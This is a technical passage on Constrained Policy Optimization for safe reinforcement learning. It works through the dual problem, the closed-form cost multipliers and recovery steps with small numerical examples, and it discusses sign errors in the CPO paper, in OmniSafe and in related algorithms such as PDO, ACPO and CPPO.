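The dual has m + 1 unknowns, which reduces the point robot's problem from 2,800 unknowns to two with one limit and four with three. After conjugate gradient computes H⁻¹g and each H⁻¹bᵢ, the program uses dot products to compute q, r and S, which together contain 3 distinct numbers for one limit and 10 for three. The solver then uses only these numbers, along with c and δ. Duan and colleagues, whose policies typically have over 10,000 parameters, could solve this small problem with standard bound-constrained optimizers.

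Lim and Yoo explain why the original problem shrinks so much by proving that it always has an optimal step that is a linear combination of the m + 1 natural gradients H⁻¹g, H⁻¹b₁, …, H⁻¹bₘ. Any step x splits into such a combination and a remainder w that satisfies wᵀHy = 0 for every natural gradient y. Since Hy is g or one of the cost gradients, w changes neither the predicted reward nor any predicted cost. It can only increase the divergence, so removing it from an optimal step leaves a step that is still optimal.

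Stopping conjugate gradient early introduces a small inconsistency between two ways of computing r. For H with rows (4, 1) and (1, 3), g = (1, 2) and b = (0, 1), the exact value of r is 7/11, about 0.64. After one iteration on each system, multiplying b by the estimate of H⁻¹g gives 0.50, while multiplying g by the estimate of H⁻¹b gives 0.67. The first method is safer because, if s is computed from the estimate of H⁻¹b, the linearized cost of the final step still equals the value set by the dual solution, even though the step is no longer optimal.

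### A factor of two in the published dual

Achiam and colleagues bound ½xᵀHx by δ in their equation 11. Their equation 12 gives the dual as a maximization, which reverses every sign in D, and its last term is −λδ/2. The derivation above gives −λδ instead. The printed term would be correct if the constraint were xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The paper's appendix uses that other trust region and writes the penalty for divergence as (λ/2)(xᵀHx − δ), which produces the term −λδ/2. The term in equation 12 probably came from there. The paper's recovery step has length √(2δ/s), which fits equation 11, so the paper uses both conventions.

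Later papers confirm the correction, although none mentions the discrepancy. Duan and colleagues derive −λδ for several limits. Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020) print −λδ for the one-limit problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) also has the full term, with the names λ and ν swapped. But Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which has a chapter on CPO, repeats the original version.

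Using the printed dual with the δ of equation 11 effectively halves δ. If no cost limit is active, the step and its predicted gain both shrink by 29 percent. If a limit is active, the direction can change too. In the ellipse example, the printed dual gives λ = 2 and ν = 0, so the step becomes (0.25, 0.5) and the gain falls from 1.37 to 1. The shorter step still meets the linearized limits and stays inside the intended trust region, but some solvable problems appear unsolvable. With one limit, a policy above its limit can return to it in one step if c² ≤ 2δs, but the printed dual has a solution only up to about c² = δs. Passing 2δ to the printed formula corrects the error.

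### Fresh and learned multipliers

CPO solves for new multipliers at every update and then discards them. The older approach, primal-dual optimization (PDO), keeps ν from one update to the next and adjusts it gradually. For one limit the rule is

new ν = max(0, ν + αc)

where α is a learning rate. The penalty rises while the policy exceeds its limit and falls while it has room to spare.

Achiam and colleagues built a version of PDO that differs from CPO mainly in how it sets ν. Both algorithms take a trust-region step along H⁻¹(g − νb) with the same δ, followed by the same kind of line search. CPO computes ν from the current g, b, H and c, while PDO accumulates it from past values of c.

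PDO takes time to accumulate the penalty it needs. If the right penalty is 1 and the policy exceeds its limit by 5, PDO needs 20 updates to raise the penalty from zero to 1 with α = 0.01, and 200 with α = 0.001. During that time nothing ensures that the policy meets its limit. The required penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies CPO's λ and ν by ten at the next update, but PDO has to build up to a penalty ten times as large.

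However, CPO depends more on accurate estimates than a learned multiplier does, because it needs the size of b as well as its direction. If the estimated cost gradient is twice the true one and the policy is above its limit, a step that should close the gap closes only half of it. Achiam and colleagues had a similar problem with the ant and the humanoid, their two more complex robots. One setting of the advantage estimator greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient, and the algorithm took unsafe steps until they changed that setting. A learned multiplier can compensate for a constant scaling error over time, because ν keeps rising until the measured cost comes down.

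Lim and Yoo point out another problem with learned multipliers when there are several limits. PDO-style methods add the costs into one number, so the cost gradients can cancel or reinforce one another and the multipliers can oscillate. If two limits have nearly the same gradient and the policy violates both, PDO raises both penalties at full speed, although raising one would be enough. The dual problem accounts for this overlap through the off-diagonal entries of S.

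Researchers kept using learned multipliers after CPO. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) starts from a dual problem over policies instead of parameters, but finds it impractical to solve for large state or action spaces. It returns to adjusting ν gradually and caps its value.

### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with PDO on three simulated robots: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" with 32 state variables and 8 action variables, and a simple humanoid with 102 state variables and 10 action variables. All three ran the Circle task. The point mass and the ant also ran Gather, in which the robot earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. There were two apples and eight bombs for the point mass, and eight of each for the ant. The ant also lost 10 if it fell over, which ended the run.

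Every task had a single cost limit, so these experiments used the closed-form solution and did not test the general dual. All policies had the same hidden layers as the point robot's policy, and δ was 0.01 throughout.

| | Point-Circle | Ant-Circle | Humanoid-Circle | Point-Gather | Ant-Gather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps per batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Time steps per run | 50–65 | 500 | 1,000 | 15 | 500 |
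| Cost limit d | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Random seeds | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The limit of 0.1 in Point-Gather allows roughly one bomb in every ten runs. Some batches give a much more accurate estimate of c than others. A Point-Gather batch contains over 3,000 runs, but a Humanoid-Circle batch contains only about 50 full-length runs.

CPO kept the cost near its limit in all five environments and almost exactly at the limit in the two point-mass environments. PDO usually met the limit by the end of training but often overshot or undershot it before then. Plain TRPO, which the researchers included as a check, broke the limits, so the constraints did conflict with the reward.

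Ant-Circle shows how PDO fails. The policy roughly met the cost limit until around update 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost shot up. While the cost is below the limit, PDO's rule pushes ν toward zero, so the penalty is likely to be small just when a new skill makes it necessary. If the cost then reaches 20, twice the limit, ν rises by 0.1 per update and takes ten updates to get from zero to 1.

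The fixed-penalty runs described earlier indicate that a penalty of 1 is too weak for this robot. In those runs, Achiam and colleagues trained the ant with TRPO on the reward minus 1, 5 or 50 times the cost. (The 2017 paper prints a plus sign before the penalty, which Achiam corrected in the thesis.) A penalty of 1 was too low and 5 was already too high, plausibly because the right penalty changes during training. An ant that can barely walk has little reward to gain, so a penalty suited to a fast runner can outweigh the reward. Three values are too few to rule out a fixed penalty, and one between 1 and 5 might have done better.

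The researchers tried starting PDO with a high penalty, ν = 1000, in the two point-mass environments, which might prevent early violations. The policies met their limits, but the return could be substantially lower. The learning rate explains much of this. Costs are never negative, so c is never below −d, and with α = 0.01 the penalty can fall by at most 0.05 per update in Point-Circle and 0.001 in Point-Gather. After 1,000 updates it would still be at least 950. The experiment effectively tested a huge fixed penalty, so we can learn little from it about PDO with a moderately high initial penalty.

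PDO's learning rate may also have put it at a disadvantage on other tasks. The researchers tried 0.001 and 0.01 and reported results only for 0.01, which worked better. But the cost limits range from 0.1 to 10, so with a single rate, ν can change at very different speeds on different tasks. A Point-Gather policy that collects three times as many bombs as allowed raises ν by only 0.002 per update. ν would need 500 such updates to reach a penalty of 1 per bomb, a tenth of an apple's value. A separate rate for each task might have narrowed the gap. Having to choose a rate is itself a drawback of PDO, as the researchers point out, but the experiments don't show how well a carefully tuned PDO would have done.

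Achiam was later more cautious, still finding an advantage for CPO in these experiments but adding in the thesis that "the story is complicated and merits further analysis". According to the thesis abstract, a later benchmark, Safety Gym, revealed CPO's limits and prompted work on better rules for updating a learned multiplier.

### Cost shaping

Most of the published learning curves do not show the cost that defines the task. Because CPO's approximations can let a policy slip over its limit, Achiam and colleagues constrained a stricter cost,

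C⁺ = C + Δ, with Δ ≥ 0

where Δ is the estimated chance of soon entering an unsafe state, as described earlier for the point robot. A small neural network makes this estimate, and the algorithm retrains it at every update. For the ant and the humanoid it looks 20 time steps ahead instead of 5. Shaping also spreads out a signal that would otherwise appear only once the robot is already unsafe.

The curves show the shaped cost, C⁺, in every environment except Point-Gather, where runs lasted 15 time steps, too short for prediction to be much use. In Point-Circle, CPO therefore kept C⁺ close to the limit, and the true cost was lower by an amount that can't be read from the curves.

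In Ant-Gather the researchers multiplied Δ by 0.01, probably because the limit was only 0.2. Over 500 time steps with a discount factor of 0.995, the discounted weights add up to about 184. At full weight, an average predicted risk of about 0.1 percent per time step would therefore use up the entire limit. At a weight of 0.01, the average risk would have to reach about 11 percent to do so.

To measure the effect of shaping, Achiam and colleagues trained the ant on both tasks with and without it and compared the true costs. Shaping generally kept the true cost closer to its limit and made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error. Without it, the policies nearly but not fully met the limit.

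## The exact solution for one cost limit

For one cost limit, Achiam and colleagues derived explicit formulas for λ and ν (Theorem 2 of the CPO paper). A program can compute both multipliers from the numbers q, r, s, c and δ without an iterative solver.

A problem with two parameters is small enough to check by hand. Let H be the identity matrix, g = (1, 1), b = (1, 0) and δ = 0.01. Both parameters raise the predicted reward at the same rate, but only the first raises the predicted cost. This gives q = 2, r = 1 and s = 1. The trust region is a disk of radius √(2δ), about 0.141, and the cost limit requires the first coordinate of the step to be at most −c. Without the cost limit, the best step is the TRPO step (0.1, 0.1), with a predicted gain of 0.2.

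### Solving for the cost multiplier

For one limit, the dual problem is to minimize

D(λ, ν) = (q − 2rν + sν²)/(2λ) − cν + λδ

over λ > 0 and ν ≥ 0. For a fixed λ, this is a parabola in ν that opens upward. Its derivative, (sν − r)/λ − c, is zero at ν = (λc + r)/s. If that value is negative, the lowest permitted point is ν = 0. Therefore

ν = max(0, (λc + r)/s)

For a given λ, the best step without a cost penalty is H⁻¹g/λ, and its predicted gap is c + r/λ. Since λ is positive, this gap has the same sign as λc + r, so ν is positive exactly when the unpenalized step would break the limit.

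Substituting ν into D leaves a function of λ alone, with two formulas. Where λc + r is positive, it is

D_a(λ) = ½[(q − r²/s)/λ + (2δ − c²/s)λ] − rc/s

Elsewhere ν is zero, and what remains is the dual function of the TRPO step:

D_b(λ) = ½[q/λ + 2δλ]

### Solving for the trust-region multiplier

Apart from a constant, both functions have the form ½(A/λ + Bλ). For positive A and B, the minimum is at λ = √(A/B), where this expression equals √(AB). This gives two candidates:

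λ_a = √((q − r²/s)/(2δ − c²/s)), if the cost limit is active

λ_b = √(q/(2δ)), if it is not

The numerator q − r²/s is never negative, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The formula for λ_a applies only when the denominator 2δ − c²/s is positive, which depends on where the cost boundary lies.

Each function is valid only on its own interval. The two intervals meet at λ = −r/c, where λc + r changes sign. When c is negative, D_a applies below that point and D_b above it. When c is positive, the order is reversed. If a candidate lies outside its interval, the function's lowest value on the interval is at the end nearest the candidate, because each function falls until its minimum and rises afterwards. The program therefore projects each candidate onto its interval, where the projection of λ onto an interval from l to u is max(l, min(u, λ)). It then evaluates D_a at the first projected candidate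 and D_b at the second, and keeps the λ with the lower value.

For c = −0.05, the intervals meet at λ = 20. The first candidate is √(1/0.0175) = 7.559, which lies below 20, as it should. There D_a is 0.182. The second candidate is 10, which lies outside its interval, so projection moves it to 20, where D_b is 0.25. The lower value belongs to λ = 7.559. Then ν = 1 − 0.05 × 7.559 = 0.622, and the step is

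x = (g − νb)/λ = (0.378, 1)/7.559 = (0.05, 0.132)

The predicted gain is 0.182, the same as the dual value. The first coordinate is at its limit, and the squared length of the step is 0.02, so the step also reaches the edge of the trust region.

At the same λ, D_a is never above D_b, because D_a is the lowest value over all ν, including negative ones, and D_b is the value at ν = 0. Without projection, the comparison would therefore favor the active branch even when the limit has no effect. With c = −0.12, the TRPO step leaves a predicted gap of −0.02, so it is the right answer. The unprojected λ_a is 13.36, and D_a there is 0.195, less than the 0.2 of the TRPO step. The intervals now meet at 8.33, so projection moves λ_a there, which raises D_a to 0.203, and the comparison correctly selects λ_b = 10. A program that skipped the projection would take λ = 13.36 and ν = 0, which gives the step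 (0.075, 0.075) and loses a quarter of the available gain.

At λ = −r/c, the two functions have the same value and slope, so together they form one smooth convex curve. Only one candidate can therefore lie in its own interval, unless both are at the meeting point. Checking which one does would make it unnecessary to compare their values.

### The theorem as printed

Theorem 2 uses the minimizing convention of the CPO paper's appendix, so its g and r have the opposite sign from those used here, and its δ equals 2δ here. Its formulas are ν = max(0, (λc − r)/s) and x = −H⁻¹(g + νb)/λ. The dual of a minimization problem is a maximization, so the theorem's branch functions are −D_a and −D_b, and the program keeps the larger value. For the example, the inputs become g = (−1, −1), r = −1 and δ = 0.02, and the solution is again λ = 7.559 and ν = 0.622.

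It is easy to mistakenly combine the gradient of a reward to be maximized with the printed λc − r, as OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, does. Errors also arise in copying formulas. A student walkthrough titled *Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO)* leaves out the square root and gives λ as A/B, which would be 57.1 in the example instead of 7.559. This can't be right, because multiplying all rewards by ten must multiply λ by ten, but it multiplies A/B by a hundred.

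Later papers use the theorem without changing its substance. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) restates it in the minimizing form for agents that learn together. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) derives it again for maximization. That paper limits the Euclidean length of the parameter change instead of the KL divergence, so H is the identity matrix, as in the example. It uses r, s and t for the quantities called q, r and s here.

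### Does the cost boundary cut the trust region?

The cost boundary is the set of steps with c + bᵀx = 0. To find out whether it passes through the trust region, we look for the boundary point with the smallest xᵀHx. This point is

x₀ = −(c/s)H⁻¹b

and its value of xᵀHx is c²/s. The trust region contains the steps for which xᵀHx is at most 2δ. The boundary therefore cuts the trust region if c²/s is less than 2δ and misses it if c²/s is greater. (Achiam and colleagues print x₀ without its minus sign, which doesn't affect the test.)

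Taking square roots turns the test into a comparison of distances. If we measure the length of a step by √(xᵀHx), the boundary is |c|/√s away from the current policy, and the trust region has radius √(2δ). In *CSPO* (2026), Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon use the Euclidean version of this distance, which is c divided by the length of b. They point out that correcting a violation of a given size takes a longer step where the cost gradient is smaller.

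The test does not depend on the units of cost. Multiplying all costs by ten multiplies c by ten and s by a hundred, which leaves c²/s unchanged. But if c is correct and the estimate of the cost gradient b is twice as long as it should be, s is four times too large and the boundary appears to be half as far away as it is. Some problems without a solution will then appear to have one.

### The four cases

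The signs of c and of 2δ − c²/s divide the possible situations into four cases:

| | Boundary cuts the trust region (2δ − c²/s > 0) | Boundary misses it (2δ − c²/s < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit met (c < 0) | Some steps are allowed, including no change. Solve with the formulas. | Every step is allowed. Take the TRPO step. |
| Limit broken (c > 0) | Some steps are allowed, but not "no change". Solve with the formulas. | No step is allowed. Use the recovery step. |

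*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* proves the two entries on the right. When c²/s equals 2δ, the boundary only touches the trust region. If c is negative, every step is still allowed, and Lim and Yoo's rule for discarding limits includes this case. If c is positive, x₀ is the only allowed step, and no finite multipliers produce it.

In the example, changing c moves the boundary while everything else stays the same:

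| c | 2δ − c²/s | λ | ν | Step | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.02 | 10 | 0 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 |
| −0.12 | 0.0056 | 10 | 0 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 |
| −0.05 | 0.0175 | 7.559 | 0.622 | (0.05, 0.132) | 0.182 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 7.071 | 1 | (0, 0.141) | 0.141 |
| 0.05 | 0.0175 | 7.559 | 1.378 | (−0.05, 0.132) | 0.082 |
| 0.12 | 0.0056 | 13.36 | 2.604 | (−0.12, 0.075) | −0.045 |
| 0.2 | −0.02 | – | – | none allowed | – |

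At c = −0.2 the limit is irrelevant, because no step in the trust region can raise the predicted cost by 0.2. At c = −0.12 the boundary cuts the trust region, but the TRPO step stays on the allowed side. The TRPO step raises the predicted cost by 0.1, so the limit starts to matter at c = −0.1. In general, it matters once c + r√(2δ/q) is positive. CPO therefore takes full TRPO steps even near the limit, until the next one would cross it, which leaves little room for error in c or b.

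At c = 0.05 the policy already violates the cost limit, but the dual problem still gives a valid step. The multiplier ν rises to 1.378, so the penalized gradient g − νb becomes (−0.378, 1) and the first parameter now decreases. The step removes the whole predicted violation and uses the rest of the trust region to gain reward. Larger violations leave less of the trust region for reward. Beyond c = 0.1 the step is predicted to lower the reward, and as c approaches 0.141 both multipliers grow without bound. At c = 0.14, λ is 50 and ν is 8.

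The limit can be inactive even when the current policy violates it. If g were (−1, 1), reducing the first parameter would raise the predicted reward and lower the predicted cost. The TRPO step would be (−0.1, 0.1), which moves the predicted gap from c = 0.05 to −0.05 without any penalty, so ν is 0.

OmniSafe numbers the cases and records the number at every update. Every step is allowed in case 3, and no step is allowed in case 0. In cases 1 and 2, the boundary cuts the trust region. The policy is at or above its limit in case 1 and below it in case 2. A code comment beside case 1 wrongly describes the whole trust region as infeasible, but the code still solves the problem with the formulas.

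### Sliding along the boundary

For a problem with at least one allowed step, a geometric procedure gives the same answer without intervals or a comparison of branches:

1. Compute the TRPO step. If its predicted gap, c + r√(2δ/q), is zero or negative, take it.
2. Otherwise, go to the nearest boundary point, x₀ = −(c/s)H⁻¹b.
3. Compute the direction d = H⁻¹g − (r/s)H⁻¹b. Since bᵀd = r − r = 0, moving along d leaves the predicted cost unchanged.
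4. Move along d to the edge of the trust region.

The procedure works because the best allowed step must lie on the cost limit's boundary whenever the TRPO step breaks the limit. If the best allowed step were strictly inside the boundary, a small move from there toward the TRPO step would raise the predicted reward without leaving the trust region or breaking the limit, so a better allowed step would exist.

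The distance to move in line 4 follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Because x₀ᵀHd is zero, the squared lengths of the two movements add up. The first uses c²/s of the available 2δ. A movement td uses t²(q − r²/s), so

t = √((2δ − c²/s)/(q − r²/s))

This is 1/λ_a, and x₀ + td is the step Theorem 2 gives. The multiplier thus measures the reward still available along the boundary relative to the room left in the trust region.

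For c = −0.05, the TRPO step has a predicted gap of 0.05, so it fails the test. The nearest boundary point is (0.05, 0), and the slide direction is (0, 1). The remaining distance is √(0.02 − 0.0025) = 0.132, so the solution is again (0.05, 0.132). For c = 0.05, the slide starts from (−0.05, 0) and has the same length.

Lim and Yoo use this procedure in their solver for several limits, after a change of coordinates that turns the trust region into a ball. They find t from a quadratic equation and keep the larger root, because the gain increases with t. With one limit, the linear term of that equation is zero, which leaves the square root above. They note that in this case their formulas reduce to Theorem 2 with H equal to the identity.

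### Exact for the linearized problem only

An active limit puts the step exactly on the linearized boundary, with no margin. If the true cost curves upward along the step, the new policy breaks the limit even when b and c are free of sampling error. Lim and Yoo show that the cost can exceed its limit by at most Lδ, where L is the largest curvature of the true cost near the step, measured relative to H. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* gives the same bound when H is the identity. With L = 1, the bound in the example is 0.01, a fifth of the original margin when c is −0.05.

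The cost gradient may also change direction during the step, so a step that starts parallel to the boundary can end up crossing it. Lim and Yoo bound the angle of this turn by arcsin(L√(2δ/s)), which is about 8 degrees for L = 1 in the example. The bound is weaker when s is small, because the same curvature turns a shorter gradient further. In practice L is unknown, so we can't use either bound to tell whether a particular step is safe.

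Errors in the gradients can be much larger, and solving the small problem exactly does not correct them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* solves the same small problem as CPO but obtains g and b by differentiating through a simulator. Its four robot tasks limit the total cost over a fixed number of time steps. In the paper's tests, the usual estimate from advantages sometimes had an error larger than the actual change in cost, while the estimate from simulator gradients was far more accurate. On the Ant task, 6.4 percent of updates near the limit violated it, compared with 24.6 percent for CPO. The new method also adapts the size of its trust region, so the gradients may not account for the whole difference. But when the researchers kept the rest of the method and estimated the gradients from sampled returns, learning became slow and unstable.

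### Degenerate cases

**If the reward gradient is a positive multiple of the cost gradient**, q − r²/s is zero, so an active limit gives λ_a = 0 and the formula for the step becomes 0/0. For example, with g = (2, 0) and c = −0.05, every point on the cost limit's boundary inside the trust region has the same predicted gain of 0.1. Lim and Yoo choose the shortest such step, x₀ = (0.05, 0), which uses an eighth of the permitted divergence.

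OmniSafe adds 10⁻⁸ to s and λ before dividing by them. This prevents division by zero but does not reliably produce the right step. OmniSafe uses PyTorch, which defaults to single precision, where 1 + 10⁻⁸ rounds to 1. Even with the correct sign of r, the formulas would then return a zero step for this example instead of (0.05, 0).

Gradients that are almost parallel are more likely in practice. With g = (1, 0.01) and c = −0.05, the step is (0.05, 0.132). If sampling error changes the 0.01 to −0.01, the step becomes (0.05, −0.132). The slide uses seven-eighths of the permitted divergence but contributes less than 3 percent of the predicted gain, so stopping at x₀ would lose little of that gain. Noise may also determine the slide's direction. Gradients that point in opposite directions don't cause this problem, because the TRPO step then lowers the cost as fast as possible.

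**The cost gradient is near zero.** This can happen when a policy never leaves the safe strip during a batch. Then s is close to zero, and r²/s and c²/s are unreliable or undefined. If c is clearly negative, the limit cannot matter, and the TRPO step is correct. OmniSafe takes this step (its case 4) when c is negative and bᵀb is at most 10⁻⁶. Unlike the intersection test, this threshold depends on the units of cost. Dividing all costs by 1,000 reduces a cost gradient of length 1 to the threshold, and OmniSafe then ignores a limit that may be active. Comparing c² with 2δs avoids both the division and the threshold.

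If c is positive and b is near zero, a small step is unlikely to repair the violation, and the estimated direction of b may be mostly noise. Lim and Yoo exclude any limit for which √s is below a small threshold, even if the policy violates that limit. This keeps the calculation stable, but the update then ignores the violation. Belouadah and colleagues keep the limit and add a small constant to the squared length of b in the denominator, which keeps the correction bounded.

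**When the policy is almost exactly at its limit**, c is close to zero. As c approaches zero, the point −r/c where the intervals meet moves to infinity, and it changes sign when c does. At c = 0 there is only one interval, and the active branch applies if r is positive and the TRPO branch otherwise. The solution still changes smoothly. In the example, the first coordinate of the step moves steadily from 0.05 to −0.05 as c goes from −0.05 to 0.05. The difficulty comes only from dividing by c, which the sliding procedure never does.

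**Conjugate gradient stops early.** The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds for exact values of q, r and s, but approximate values can violate it. In the earlier example, H has rows (4, 1) and (1, 3), g = (1, 2) and b = (0, 1), and the exact value of q − r²/s is 0.25. After one iteration on each system, q is 1.25 and s is 0.333. If the program computes r as g times the estimate of H⁻¹b, as OmniSafe does, r is 0.667 and q − r²/s is −0.083. The formula for λ_a then contains the square root of a negative number. More iterations make this less likely, but when the gradients are nearly parallel, the exact value is close to zero and even a small error can make it negative.

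Lim and Yoo avoid the problem by defining q, r and s as yᵀHy, yᵀHz and zᵀHz, where y and z are the estimates of H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b. These are inner products of the same two vectors, so the inequality holds however inaccurate y and z are. In the example, r becomes 0.583 and q − r²/s becomes 0.229, close to the exact value. These definitions require at most one extra multiplication by H for each gradient.

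## The recovery step when no allowed step meets the limit

A policy that breaks its limit needs a recovery step only if no single update can bring it back. In the two-parameter example, H is the identity, g = (1, 1), b = (1, 0) and δ = 0.01, and no step in the trust region lowers the predicted cost by more than 0.141. If the gap c is 0.05, the dual problem still gives a step that closes it, (−0.05, 0.132). Achiam and colleagues note that CPO can sometimes recover from a bad step with an ordinary update like this one. If c is 0.2, no step in the trust region reaches the limit, so CPO needs another rule for choosing the step.

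### The step that lowers cost most

CPO's recovery step ignores reward and lowers the predicted cost as far as the trust region allows:

minimize c + bᵀx subject to ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

This is the TRPO problem with −b in place of g. The same substitution turns q into s, so the TRPO formula gives

x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b

The predicted cost changes by bᵀx = −√(2δ/s) × s = −√(2δs), so the smallest gap an allowed step can achieve is c − √(2δs). CPO needs the recovery step when this gap is positive, which is equivalent to the intersection test.

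For c = 0.2, the recovery step is (−0.141, 0), which reduces the gap to 0.059 and the predicted reward by 0.141. An allowed step can now meet the limit, so CPO can solve the dual problem for the next update. If the gradients and H stay the same, that update is (−0.059, 0.129), which closes the gap and raises the predicted reward by 0.070. A larger violation takes more updates to correct. With c = 1, CPO makes seven recovery updates before an eighth update can reach the limit. The distance each update can move also shrinks with the square root of δ, so at δ = 0.0001 a policy with c = 0.2 needs 14 recovery updates instead of one.

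The recovery step depends only on the direction of b. If the estimate of b is twice as long as it should be, H⁻¹b is twice too large and s is four times too large, but the step divides H⁻¹b by √s, so the errors cancel. The test that triggers recovery, however, also depends on the length of b. With the doubled estimate, the calculated maximum cost reduction is 0.283, so at c = 0.2 the program solves the dual problem and takes the step (−0.1, 0.1). This leaves a true gap of 0.1, whereas recovery would have left 0.059.

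The pseudocode also applies a line search to the recovery step, shortening it until the sampled cost meets the limit. A recovery step is not expected to meet the limit at any length, so this test, as written, would reject nearly every recovery step. A workable program needs a weaker test, such as accepting any decrease in the cost surrogate.

### The limit of the ordinary solution

Achiam and colleagues justify the direction by what happens to the ordinary solution as the set of allowed steps shrinks. When the cost limit is active, that solution has two parts, a move to the nearest boundary point and a slide along the boundary:

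x = −(c/s)H⁻¹b + t(H⁻¹g − (r/s)H⁻¹b), with t = √((2δ − c²/s)/(q − r²/s))

As c rises toward √(2δs), the numerator in t goes to zero, so the slide vanishes. The first part becomes −(√(2δs)/s)H⁻¹b, which equals the recovery step. Both multipliers grow, and their ratio ν/λ approaches √(2δ/s). As ν grows, the penalized gradient g − νb turns toward −b and the reward gradient loses its influence.

In the example, the step at c = 0.14 is (−0.14, 0.02). At c = 0.1414, the only allowed step that meets the limit is (−0.1414, 0), and CPO takes this same step for any larger c. The update therefore does not jump when CPO switches to the recovery rule.

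This argument is convincing near the threshold, where almost no room remains to improve reward. It is weaker when c is 1, because many different steps then leave the policy over its limit and none of them is close to an ordinary solution. The better reason for the recovery step in that case is that it is predicted to lower the cost more than any other allowed step.

### Should recovery consider reward?

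The recovery step can reduce reward. It changes the predicted reward by −r√(2δ/s), which is a loss whenever r is positive. In the example, the loss is 0.141, while an unconstrained update could gain at most 0.2.

Turning the recovery step by 10 degrees toward higher reward gives (−0.139, 0.025), which keeps 98.5 percent of the predicted cost reduction and shrinks the loss of reward by 19 percent. The recovery step already gives the largest predicted cost reduction, so a slight turn changes the cost only to second order, while it changes the reward to first order. Larger turns give up more of the cost reduction relative to the reward they save. Turning by 45 degrees avoids the loss of reward entirely but gives up 29 percent of the cost reduction.

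One argument for the pure step is that recovery may last only an update or two, and later updates can regain lost reward but cannot undo the costs the robot incurs while its policy is over the limit. The step also raises the predicted reward when r is negative, so lowering cost and raising reward need not conflict.

Average-Constrained Policy Optimization (ACPO) brings the reward gradient into the recovery step. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo developed it in *ACPO* (2023) for problems that measure reward and cost as long-run averages per time step instead of discounted sums. In the notation used here, their recovery step is

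x = −√(2δ) [t H⁻¹b/√s + (1 − t) H⁻¹g/√q]

where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. With t = 1 this is CPO's step. The researchers explain the second term as a way to balance recovery against the "regret" of moving away from the policy with the best reward.

The formula does the opposite, because it subtracts the reward gradient. For t = 0.75, the example's step is (−0.131, −0.025). It lowers the predicted cost by 0.131 and the predicted reward by 0.156, so it reduces cost less and loses more reward than CPO's step. In general, the predicted cost falls by √(2δs) × (t + (1 − t)ρ), where ρ = r/√(qs) is never more than 1. This is at most CPO's reduction of √(2δs). The predicted reward falls by √(2δq) × (tρ + 1 − t), which is at least CPO's loss of ρ√(2δq). Adding the reward term instead of subtracting it would fit the stated reason. The step would then be (−0.081, 0.025), which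 loses only 0.056 in reward but reduces cost much less.

The minus sign seems deliberate. Elsewhere, *ACPO* describes t = 0 as lowering the reward and argues that this must also lower the cost in its environments. That may be true where reward comes from risky behavior, and lowering the reward could help if the estimate of b were much noisier than the estimate of g. But this argument differs from the one about avoiding regret. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, repeats both the rule and the original reason.

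The ACPO paper's experiments do not settle which value of t is best. The paper tests several values on the point robot's Circle task and concludes that CPO's rule, t = 1, does not perform best, but the same sentence lists t = 0.75 and t = 1 as the best values. The choice matters more in ACPO than in the original CPO experiments because ACPO uses δ = 0.0001, so each update can reduce the constraint violation by only a tenth as much.

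### Recovering while a compliant step still exists

Other algorithms use a recovery rule as soon as the policy exceeds its cost limit, even if an ordinary update could bring it back within the limit. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) presents one such algorithm, C-TRPO, which defines its trust regions using a divergence that becomes infinite at the cost limit. These regions contain only safe policies, at least with exact estimates. The divergence is undefined for a policy already over the limit, so C-TRPO then takes steps aimed only at lowering cost.

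Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization*, give a different reason. They accept that the ordinary problem can have a solution when the policy is over its limit, but argue that inaccurate cost estimates often make the resulting policy break the limit again. Their algorithm, CPPO, first checks whether any step can meet the limit without lowering the predicted reward. If so, it takes the step that lowers cost the most without lowering the predicted reward. If not, it takes the step that meets the limit with the smallest loss of reward, as CPO would.

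CPPO chooses new probabilities for the sampled actions and then trains the network to match them, so it does not solve for a parameter step directly. The geometry is similar, though, and the three rules are easy to compare in the example with c = 0.05:

| Rule | Step | Predicted gap afterward | Predicted reward change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the dual problem (CPO) | (−0.05, 0.132) | 0 | +0.082 |
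| Lower cost without losing reward (CPPO) | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.05 | 0 |
| Lower cost as far as possible (C-TRPO) | (−0.141, 0) | −0.091 | −0.141 |

CPO's step ends exactly at the limit, while the other rules leave a margin but give up some reward. At c = 0.12, however, CPPO's rule leaves no margin, because no step both meets the limit and preserves the reward, and it selects the same step as CPO, (−0.12, 0.075).

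### Three tiers for a limit on risk

In Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization, Tangri and Calliess require the probability that a run's total cost exceeds d to be at most ε. To enforce this, they use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability using only the mean μ and variance σ² of a run's cost. The bound is at most ε when μ is below d and

B = (1/ε − 1)σ² − (d − μ)² ≤ 0

With ε = 0.02, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. The algorithm therefore has two constraints, B ≤ 0 and μ ≤ d, and a policy may be able to satisfy one but not the other.

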